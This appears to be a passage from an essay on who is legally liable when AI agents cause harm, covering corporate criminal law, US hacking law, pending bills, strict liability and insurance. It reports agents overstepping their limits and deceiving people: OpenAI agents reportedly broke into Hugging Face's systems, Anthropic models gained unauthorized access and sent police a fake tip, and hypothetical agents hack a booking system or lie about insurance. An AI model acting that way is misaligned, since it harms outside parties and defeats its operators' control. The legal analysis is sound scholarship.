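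TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that, instead of suing, he has asked for $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the models did. If OpenAI agreed, Hugging Face would get compensation and an explanation, perhaps sooner than through a court. But OpenAI would be free to refuse, and a smaller victim with less public attention would have little hope of such a deal.

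### The same break-in with several firms behind the agent

It is uncertain whether the law treats the break-in as OpenAI's wrongdoing, even though OpenAI was the only company behind the agents. It would be even less certain who was responsible if the developer, vendor and deployer were different firms.

Suppose in the cold-store example the warehouse had no free rooms, and the wholesaler's logistics agent broke into the warehouse's booking system to cancel another customer's reservation. The model developer might know that its model sometimes breaks into systems when it can't finish a task any other way, and the agent vendor might know that it had removed a safeguard. The wholesaler might know only that its agent was surprisingly good at finding rooms in busy weeks.

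Together, these facts resemble what LASST alleges about OpenAI. But each of the three firms knows only one of them, so perhaps none knowingly caused the break-in. In OpenAI's case, a court can look for all of this knowledge within one company, although it may still be unclear whether any individual there knew enough.

Section 1714.46 would stop all three firms from blaming the agent, since one developed the AI, another probably modified it and the third used it. But each firm could still blame the others. The model developer could say that the vendor removed the safeguard, and the vendor could say that the wholesaler let the agent work unsupervised. The wholesaler could reply that no one had warned it what the model might do.

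An injunction would also be harder to design. An order against the wholesaler would leave thousands of other firms using the same model, while one against the model developer would reach all of them, but the developer might not control what permissions each customer gives its agent. The warehouse company would also first have to identify the developer and the vendor, whereas Hugging Face had to contact only OpenAI.

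## Corporate crime without a guilty person

LASST and California are suing OpenAI, but no one has charged it with a crime. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a company has no mind. To convict a company, a court needs either a rule about whose state of mind counts as the company's or an offence that requires no mens rea.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent in the cold-store example, looking for a low price, falsely tells the warehouse company's booking agent that the cheese is already insured, which earns the wholesaler a discount. An employee who knowingly told this lie would probably be guilty of fraud, but no one at the wholesaler asked for the lie, expected it or knew about it.

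### Borrowing an employee's guilt

In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates that its assistant traffic manager had arranged for a sugar refiner. The railway objected that the fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court replied that corporations now conducted most business, so exempting them would leave the government almost no way to control it.

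Federal courts now apply this rule, called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), to crimes in general. A company is guilty if an employee or other legal agent commits a crime while doing the company's work and at least partly for its benefit, even if company policy forbids it. In 1972 an appeals court upheld Hilton Hotels' antitrust conviction because a purchasing agent in Portland had threatened a supplier against his managers' instructions.

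The rule is harsh on companies, but it requires a guilty human. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* considers a small trading firm whose AI agent trades when the human traders are unavailable. The firm's guilt would depend "on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and software has no intent in the criminal law's usual sense. The wholesaler would escape a fraud conviction for the same reason. But if a manager had given the agent a vague goal because she expected it to lie, as many participants in the die-rolling experiments seem to have done, she would be the offender and the company would share her guilt.

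### Adding up what employees know

A court can treat a company as knowing something that no single employee knows. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above that amount, but the Bank of New England did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. An appeals court upheld the bank's conviction and $1.24 million fine in 1987.

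Collective knowledge was not enough on its own to convict the bank. The offence also required the bank to have acted wilfully, so the jury had to find that some employee acted wilfully or that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duty. In 2010 another appeals court refused to let the government prove a company's state of mind in a civil fraud case by combining what innocent employees knew. So even if one of the wholesaler's employees knew that the cheese was uninsured and another knew that the agent sometimes made things up, the company would not have intended to deceive anyone.

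Pooling also applies only within a single company. Suppose staff at the tool provider know that its service sometimes confuses one food with another, and staff at the warehouse company know that the booking agent accepts any temperature. A single company that employed them all would know that a wrong figure could reach a cold room unchecked. Because they work for separate firms, each firm knows only one of these facts, and neither could be guilty of an offence that required knowledge of both.

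A court can count a contractor's knowledge as a company's own if the contractor was its legal agent, but a tool provider is not usually the agent of everyone who queries its service. Separate firms can be held liable together for conspiracy or complicity, but these generally require an agreement or deliberate help. A corporate group might even gain by dividing risky work among subsidiaries, although a court could find wilful blindness if the group did this to avoid learning something.

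### From the directing mind to the senior manager

British courts traditionally looked for a company's "directing mind and will", meaning its directors and a few other people at the top. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelves. Tesco had a defence if the mistake was another person's fault and Tesco itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person", so his failure to check the shelves was not Tesco's failure.

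This rule favoured large companies, whose directors are rarely close to the wrongdoing. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and 193 people died, a manslaughter case against the ferry's owner collapsed. The prosecution could not prove that anyone senior enough was personally guilty, and the judge refused to add several people's failings together. List uses this disaster to argue for holding companies themselves responsible.

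HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* describes how Parliament relaxed the rule in two steps. From 26 December 2023, a company was guilty of fraud and other economic crimes if a senior manager committed them. From 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to every criminal offence. Willkie notes that these offences include computer misuse and breaches of health and safety law.

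According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), whether someone is a senior manager depends on their real influence over decisions, not their job title. The new rule covers companies of any size, sometimes for conduct entirely abroad, and a good compliance programme is no defence. A company can also be guilty of an offence of which it was the victim.

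Parliament changed whose guilt counts against a company, but a person must still commit the offence, and the test for that is the same. The section, which Watson Farley & Williams quote, applies where a senior manager "commits an offence". If the wholesaler's head of logistics knew nothing of the agent's lie, she committed no fraud that could be attributed to the company.

The change could still matter for hacking. Under UK law, a person can be guilty of unauthorised access without having any particular computer in mind. A senior manager who released an agent intending it to break into any system that blocked it would therefore be guilty, and since June her company would be too. A manager who only thought a break-in was possible would not be guilty of that offence.

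### Offences that judge the company's own systems

Another approach is to punish a company for failing to stop a crime. Under UK law since 1 September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. It can be liable even if its managers did not know about the fraud. McDermott explains that the organisation has a full defence if it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud.

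To convict a company of failing to prevent fraud, prosecutors must first prove the underlying fraud, which only a person can commit. No person committed fraud in the lie about insurance, so the wholesaler is not guilty of the offence, however poor its procedures were. In other respects the offence seems well suited to AI agents, because it depends on the precautions a company took.

Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closer to judging the company itself. A prosecutor can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness from its corporate culture, meaning its attitudes, policies, rules and practices. The prosecutor need only show that the culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. The wholesaler might well meet this test if it had praised its agent's savings and ignored complaints that the agent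 lied.

Under the Code, an employee, agent or officer must still have performed the physical part of the crime. Prosecutors would have to argue that the people who kept the AI agent running performed it, and that argument might fail. Prosecutors have also rarely used the culture test, so there are few decisions to indicate how a court would treat software.

After the failed ferry prosecution, Britain created an offence for deaths that does not require any individual to be guilty. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach. If someone had died from the cheese, a court could examine how the wholesaler chose, tested and supervised its agent. One missing check would probably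 not fall far enough below the expected standard to be a gross breach, but ignoring warnings for years might.

| Route | What prosecutors must find | If no human intended the act |
|---|---|---|
| US respondeat superior | A guilty employee or other legal agent | Fails for crimes of intent |
| US collective knowledge | Knowledge spread among one company's staff | May prove knowledge, but not intent |
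| UK senior-manager rule | A guilty senior manager | Fails for crimes of intent |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | A fraud by an associated person | Fails |
| Australian corporate culture | A culture that tolerated or led to the offence | May succeed |
| UK corporate manslaughter | A gross failure in how the company was run | May succeed, but only after a death |

### Intent under the US hacking law

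The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Some of its offences don't require intent to cause damage, but they still require intentional access. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in parts of the Act, partly to protect people who access someone else's files by mistake. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

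A person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems would commit a crime, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the question more complex when an AI agent does it. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The difference is that the employee would have known what was happening, and prosecutors lack a person who did.

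Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Gabriel Weil, another law professor, fears the law may hold nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. He is probably right about crimes that require intent when no one wanted or expected the act. But his warning would overstate the gap if applied to all current law, since negligence does not require intent. Ohm told the senators that state tort law and federal consumer protection law could hold developers accountable in civil courts, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

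Lawyers disagree about whether repeated incidents change the legal position. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider charges under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company whose agents did this can say it didn't know they could. Anthropic, too, has disclosed that its models gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

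Kajunju's argument provides good evidence that a developer knew of a general danger. A developer that runs 10,000 tests and knows that about one in a thousand ends in a break-in can be almost certain that some agent will break into some computer. The law professor Kenneth Simons argued in 2012 that such statistical knowledge is usually less blameworthy than knowing that one particular act will cause harm. A company that builds many skyscrapers may be nearly sure that a worker will eventually die, but it doesn't knowingly kill that worker.

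The comparison makes the developer look better than it should, because the workers had agreed to a dangerous job, while the computers' owners hadn't agreed to any risk. Even so, expecting a break-in is different from intending one, and the word in the Act is "intentionally". Recklessness would describe the developer's conduct better, since the developer knew of a serious risk and took it anyway.

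### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy want to close this gap by amending the hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act distinguishes operators, who run agents, from developers, who make them. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators and developers would face criminal and civil liability under different tests.

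- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, and it failed to adopt reasonable safeguards.

The test for developers is essentially negligence. A developer that never considered whether its agent could hack would have no excuse if a reasonable developer would have found out. Negligence is easier for prosecutors to prove than the "reckless design" that Roll Call says the senators are targeting, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

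The operator's test is harder to apply. Software is not reckless in the legal sense, so a court might have to ask whether a human who did the same things would have been. LawAI, a research institute, calls this comparison the "Fictive Approach". Its paper *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues instead for giving AI agents legal duties of their own, mainly because an agent may act in ways that would be very hard for a human, leaving judges and juries with little to compare. That concern is reasonable for a thousand agents working at once, but less so for one agent that uses a stolen password.

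If the logistics agent broke into the warehouse company's booking system, as in the earlier variation, the bill would avoid the problem of split knowledge. The model developer would have to answer for its own safeguards, and the agent vendor would probably have to answer for removing one, whatever the other firm knew. The wholesaler, which knew only that its agent was good at finding rooms, would probably escape liability. But the bill covers hacking, so it would not make anyone guilty of the lie about insurance or the spoiled cheese.

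Murphy has said that executives could go to prison if their products cause harm. If the existing penalties of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applied, a first offence could bring up to a year in prison for simple unauthorized access and up to ten years for intentionally causing serious damage. A company can't go to prison, but federal courts can generally fine it up to $500,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. According to 葉, the bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases.

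The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to. No vote on it appears to have taken place. The bill lapses if Congress has not passed it when the congressional term ends on 3 January 2027. Roll Call describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House on AI regulation.

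### Whether to convict the company or its software

Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat some algorithms as a company's employees, has also argued that they can be part of its mind. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who described Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. They concluded that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Diamantis reasons that if an algorithm replaces an employee's thinking inside a company, the law should let the algorithm count towards what the company knows and intends.

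Under this approach, a court could convict the wholesaler of fraud if it found that the agent had information showing the cheese was uninsured and made the false claim to get the discount. The approach would also stop companies from reducing their liability for crimes that require intent by replacing employees with software.

The argument works better for software that a company builds and runs itself. Otto owns his notebook, and no one else writes in it. The wholesaler's agent depends on the vendor's instructions and the developer's model, so it might be part of three corporate minds. Treating the agent as an employee would not avoid this problem, since it might have two employers. A criminal court would need a better reason to condemn each of them than their shared use of a tool.

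In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider convicting the AI itself when it causes a harm that would be a crime for a person and no human is guilty or can be identified. They point out that the law already convicts companies, which have no minds of their own, and that some offences require no guilty mind. Punishing an AI might express society's condemnation and deter the people who build such systems.

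Abbott and Sarch nevertheless decide against convicting AI agents. Doing so would require radical changes to the law and could have serious drawbacks, and they think modest changes to the criminal law for people, with more civil liability, would work better. They seem right, because an agent has no money to pay a fine, and deleting it would mostly punish whoever had paid for it. Its maker could also point to the conviction as proof that the guilty party had already been punished.

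Cases with no guilty human may also be rarer than they appear. In 2014 a group of artists in Switzerland gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from an illegal online market, and it bought ecstasy pills. Swiss prosecutors seized the pills and charged no one. Yet the artists had chosen the market and surely knew it sold drugs, so the purchase was easy to trace to a human decision.

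A broader objection applies to convicting anyone without fault. The American legal scholar Henry Hart argued in 1958 that the community's moral condemnation distinguishes a criminal penalty from a civil one. If courts convict companies that did nothing wrong, a conviction becomes a weaker sign that a company deserves condemnation. Convicting a faultless company may satisfy people who want someone to punish, the desire behind Danaher's retribution gap, but only by misleading them about what the company did.

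The objection does not apply to punishing a company for its own bad systems. A developer that knows its agents break into computers and keeps testing them without safeguards deserves condemnation, even if no single employee knew enough to be guilty. Australia's culture test and the corporate manslaughter law keep conviction tied to fault. Under either, no one in the cheese case would be guilty of a crime if every firm had taken reasonable care, and the law has no good reason to close that gap in punishment.

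### The spoiled cheese as a food-safety offence

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, courts already convict firms that intended no harm. A firm commits an offence if food it is holding for sale becomes adulterated, for example by decomposing, after crossing state lines. Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone knew about the adulteration or was careless.

In *United States v Wiesenfeld Warehouse* (1964), the Supreme Court held that this covers a warehouse that stores food for other firms and sells none. The case concerned rodents, birds and insects, but the reasoning plausibly extends to a room that is too warm. The warehouse company could therefore be guilty even though its booking agent set the temperature and no employee noticed. The wholesaler could also be guilty, since it supplied some of the spoiled cheese to shops. The tool provider would probably not be guilty,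 because it held no food.

People can be convicted under the same law. Acme Markets had about 36,000 employees when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and its president, John Park, said he had left the problem to subordinates. He was convicted and fined $250, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975 because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. Park had been warned about unsanitary conditions, so his conviction was not just bad luck. An executive can avoid conviction by proving that she was powerless to prevent the violation.

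Hart's objection is more serious when prison is possible. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs had carried salmonella, although the government admitted it had no proof they knew about the contamination. A similar sentence for the warehouse company's chief executive would be hard to defend if no reasonable system would have caught the wrong temperature.

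English law is milder. Placing unsafe food on the market is an offence, but a firm has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Under *Tesco v Nattrass*, a company can sometimes blame a careless shop manager as "another person". It can't blame its software this way, because software is not a person. A wholesaler that had automated its buying would have to defend how it chose and checked the agent.

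The wholesaler could still blame another firm, but it would normally have to name that firm to the prosecutor before the hearing. Prosecutors can then charge the other firm if its act or default caused the offence. They might be able to charge the tool provider this way, even though it never handled the cheese. The naming requirement also encourages the wholesaler to find out where the 12°C figure came from. But the wholesaler can name only the firms it can identify, so a data supplier behind the tool provider might remain unnamed.

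The fine would go to the state, not to the shopper. An English court can order an offender to compensate a victim when sentencing, but usually does so only when the amount is easy to work out. Her $30,000 in medical bills might qualify. In many US states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in a civil case if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. A food-safety offence could therefore spare her from proving what a careful warehouse company would have done, although some states would still excuse a firm that took reasonable care to obey the law.

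## Rules that name in advance who must pay

A firm can be guilty of selling spoiled food even if it was not careless, but the fine goes to the state. Several proposals would apply a similar rule to compensation by deciding, before any harm occurs, which firm has to pay.

The Trump administration doubts that new rules are necessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law can achieve this. But under existing law, creators generally pay only if they were careless or their product was defective, which is narrower than Bessent's principle.

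Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, writes that few precedents establish who owes damages when an agent goes rogue or how careful a developer has to be. On 9 October the Trump administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. The task force threatened unspecified consequences, but its statement gave victims no new right to compensation.

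Courts can apply existing law without lawmakers having to predict the technology, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. But litigation is slow. The court in Mobley's case against Workday is still deciding who can sue together, and the Garcia case settled without setting an appellate precedent. More precedents also wouldn't help the shopper if every firm took reasonable care and no product was defective.

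### What strict liability changes

If a quarry's blasting breaks a neighbour's window, the quarry generally has to pay, however careful it was. The neighbour only has to prove that the blast broke the window. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that a similar rule would shift AI's risks from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from it.

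Strict liability does not necessarily lead firms to take more precautions. In the earlier example with three possible checks, the third check cost $10,000 a year and prevented only $3,200 in losses. A strictly liable firm would not buy it either, because paying the victims is cheaper.

The rule has more effect on whether a firm uses an agent at all. With two checks in place, losses still average $4,000 a year. Suppose a human buyer would cost the wholesaler $3,000 a year more than the agent but would cause none of those losses. Under negligence law, the wholesaler uses the agent and saves $3,000, while its victims lose $4,000. If the wholesaler had to pay for the losses, it would use the human buyer instead.

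### Making the developer pay

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under a rule like this, a company in Hugging Face's position would not have to prove that the developer knew about a break-in or was careless.

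Any such rule has to define which harms count. An agent that books the last cold room in town may cost a rival grocer money, but hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for that. The word "misconduct" in the title suggests that the agent must have done something wrong. If so, a court might have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been at fault. A human buyer who relied on a specialist's figure of 12°C might not have been at fault, so even if the cooperative didn't have to argue about whether the developer took enough care, it could still have to argue about whether the agent did.

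A chain of firms also makes it harder to identify the developer. One firm trained the model in the logistics agent and another built the agent. If only the first is liable, the cooperative has to seek compensation from the firm that knew least about the cheese. Making both liable gives the cooperative a better chance of finding one that can pay.

Developers would have a reason to fix dangerous tendencies before release and to charge more for risky uses. Trahan does not appear to have introduced the draft as a bill by early December.

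The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a narrower proposal that a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers wrote for state legislatures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), it would apply only to the most powerful general-purpose models and only if a model caused at least one of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

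- 100 deaths
- serious injury to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- $1 billion in property damage

Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it was defective. If several such developers contributed to the harm, each would owe the victims the full amount and could recover part of it from the others. Deployers and tool providers would be exempt. No state appears to have enacted the bill.

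The $400,000 cheese loss is far too small to qualify. Reaching $1 billion would take 2,500 such losses in a year, and a court would still have to agree to count them together. The first farmer to lose a consignment could not know whether she had a claim, because that would depend on how many others lost theirs. The threshold makes more sense for a single disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon, whose damage no deployer could afford to pay for.

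### Making the deployer pay

The case for making the deployer pay is that it chose the task and profits from it. The wholesaler knew that its agent would book rooms for food, but the model developer may not have. The cooperative also knows who the wholesaler is, and would have to prove only that the wholesaler's agent caused the loss. This rule would give the wholesaler a reason to keep risky jobs away from its agent and to buy from a vendor that agreed to share the losses.

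In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for up to €2 million if someone died or was injured, and up to €1 million for damaged property. Operators included the firm that controlled and benefited from a system's use, and any firm that kept defining the system's features and supporting it. If the logistics agent had counted as high-risk, the wholesaler and the agent vendor would probably both have been liable. The Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

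In the United States, the closest proposal is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 and which does not appear to have reached a vote. PYMNTS reports that doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would remain responsible for verifying what their AI tools tell them, while developers would have to publish their models' specifications. That seems fair to a doctor who reads a diagnosis before acting on it, but it suits AI agents less well because people use them to avoid reviewing each step. A patient would also still have to prove that the doctor was careless, so the act would settle who is responsible without guaranteeing payment.

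Pearson (2026), by contrast, would shield end users from negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. This is reasonable for a private person whose shopping agent misbehaves. The wholesaler needs this protection less, since it can know that soft cheese must be kept cold without understanding neural networks.

The Future of Life Institute objects, more convincingly, that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. With the $24,000 cap from the earlier example, a strictly liable wholesaler would bear nearly all of the cooperative's loss, and the vendor would have little reason to improve its agent. The ARCH Act would cancel contracts that force other firms to cover a developer's liability.

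Under another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), developers, distributors and deployers could all owe the victim the full amount, rather than only one of them, and would then divide it according to their contributions. But the bill is based on product liability, so the victim would have to prove a defect.

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes a similar split among state bills. Some would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. This protection rewards firms for adopting good procedures but leaves the shopper unpaid when those procedures fail. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March 2026 discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which has not become law. It would require developers and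 deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, but victims would still have to prove that a firm had failed to do so.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions lowest. In 1972 he and Jon Hirschoff added that a court can do this without calculating those costs. It can identify the party best placed to compare them and act on the result, make that party pay for accidents, and let it decide which precautions are worthwhile.

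In the earlier figures for the cold-store example, three firms had identical checks. Suppose instead that all five firms have different precautions available. Without any precautions, wrong temperatures would cost $100,000 a year for each wholesaler that uses the agent.

| Firm | Precaution | Yearly cost per wholesaler | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to question odd numbers | $5,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
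| Agent vendor | Compare each temperature with a safe range for that food | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Wholesaler | Have a clerk approve food bookings | $30,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Tool provider | Check its table against a second source | $500 | $20,000 | $20,500 |
| Warehouse company | Flag warm rooms booked for food | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

The agent vendor has the lowest total cost, although the tool provider has the cheapest precaution and the wholesaler's clerk would catch the most errors. If the vendor had to pay for these losses, it would add the check without a court order. It would probably also raise its price by about $11,000 a year, so the wholesaler would learn what the agent really costs.

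On these figures, the model developer is the worst choice. It might be the best choice when an agent hacks into other companies' computers, because the developer can find that tendency in testing and train against it for every customer. In the PocketOS case, Railway, which neither developed nor deployed the agent, could probably have taken the cheapest precaution. A law that names the same kind of firm for every harm will therefore often name the wrong one.

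Making one firm pay can also mean that other firms skip useful precautions. Once the vendor has added its check, the tool provider could spend $500 to catch four fifths of the remaining errors, which would save another $8,000. The vendor would be willing to pay for that, but it might not know that the tool provider exists if the wholesaler connected the temperature service itself.

One remedy is to let the vendor, after paying the cooperative, recover money from a careless tool provider. The firms would still argue about fault, but the cooperative would not have to wait for the result. Naming the payer in advance requires at least rough estimates like those in the table, though, and a legislature writing a rule for all AI agents would mostly be guessing at them.

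### Insurance and compensation funds

A liable firm may be unable to pay, which is why most countries require drivers to have insurance. Requiring insurance for AI agents would not by itself make anyone liable, so victims would still have to prove whatever the underlying law demanded. Lawmakers could go further and make the insurer pay first. A 2018 British statute requires the insurer of an automated car to compensate people injured while the car was driving itself, and allows the insurer to then claim from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible.

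If the wholesaler had to insure its agent on those terms, its insurer would pay the cooperative and the shopper and then pursue the tool provider. The insurer would have more money and expertise to pursue that dispute than either victim. It could also reward care by charging less for agents with temperature checks. With losses of $4,000 a year, a premium might be around $6,000. But in a chain of companies, the law would have to specify whose policy pays first, or the wholesaler's and the warehouse company's insurers could each wait for the other.

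Insurers find AI agents harder to price than cars, partly because they have few past claims to go on. One faulty update to a popular model could also ruin cheese for a thousand wholesalers on the same day, at a cost of $400 million. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary policies, while others sell separate cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if an AI system performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A policy like that might not cover the ruined cheese, because an agent that gets one booking in 10,000 badly wrong may be performing as expected.

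Victims would have to prove even less under a compensation fund. Britain's motor insurers jointly finance a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers. If AI firms paid a levy into a similar fund, the shopper would have to prove that an AI agent had made her ill, but not whose agent it was. A fund handles a long chain better than any other proposal, but it does the least to encourage care, because careful and careless firms pay the same levy unless the fund can charge risky firms more. It also gives no firm a reason to explain what happened.

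For the largest disasters, lawmakers could combine insurance with a fund, as the US Congress did for nuclear power in 1975. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The insurance also covers suppliers' liability, so victims do not have to work out which firm made the faulty part. AI developers might accept a similar scheme, especially if it capped what they owed, but victims or taxpayers would then bear any losses above the cap.

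### Registered agents with duties of loyalty

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* would make it easier to identify the firm behind an agent, but it would do little to make that firm pay. The June 2026 draft (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let people appoint an AI agent to manage their purchases, posts and account settings on large online platforms. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the platforms would have to admit these agents on fair terms, and the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

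The agents would owe their users duties that no contract could remove. They would have to follow instructions, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, keep auditable records and act with ordinary prudence. In practice the duties would fall on the providers, and the FTC could seek civil penalties or cancel a registration. The rules require loyalty to the user, so a shopping agent that took commissions for recommending worse products would violate them.

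The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs far more than she expected. The user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider could each say that another should pay. The bill's duties mainly protect users, so they would do even less for people outside the transaction, like the shopper who ate the cheese. The bill concerns consumers' agents, so it would not cover the wholesaler's agent.

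The bill's most useful rule for chains of agents would bar an agent from handing its authority to another agent without permission, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports. A user would then at least know when another firm's software had joined the task. But even if the bill had covered businesses, the rule might not have applied to the cheese booking, because the booking agent was acting for the warehouse company, not the wholesaler.

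Registration would also help victims find a firm to sue. (The AI LEAD Act would similarly require foreign developers to appoint someone to receive legal papers in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*.) Warner introduced his bill on 21 July as S. 5051. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and no vote on it appears to have taken place. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

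### Making the agent itself liable

An agent could also be the party that pays, if the law let it own money. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide up as they need. On this view, a society could give an agent the duty to pay for harm without giving it the right to vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

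Leibo and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, the victim has no one to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with distant or hidden shipowners by letting claimants sue the ship itself, which a court can seize and sell. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software.

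If the law required each agent to hold $500,000, the cooperative and the shopper could claim their $430,000 from the logistics agent without working out which firm had been careless. They would still have to prove that the agent had done something the law made it liable for. In a chain of agents, they might also have to choose whether to claim against the logistics agent or the booking agent.

The firms behind the agent could use it to avoid liability. If the agent held only $50,000 and no one else was liable, the victims would lose $380,000. Shipping law offers a model for agent liability, but it also shows this danger. An 1851 US statute lets shipowners who were not personally at fault cap what they owe at the ship's value after the voyage. In 1914 the Supreme Court allowed the *Titanic*'s owner to seek that protection, when the lifeboats and fares that would count toward the cap came to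 about $92,000. An AI agent might be worth nothing after a disaster, and seizing its software would achieve little if the firm had another copy.

Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the firms liable for anything the agent could not pay. But if the firms are known and solvent, personhood would then add little more than a reserve, which compulsory insurance could provide more simply. Personhood would be most useful for agents without owners, but those agents are also the least likely to register and set money aside.

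LawAI proposes giving AI agents legal duties so that courts could hold the firms behind them liable. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent, and an agent's breach of its own duty would count as one. The agent would not need money to pay damages, because the firm would remain liable for them.

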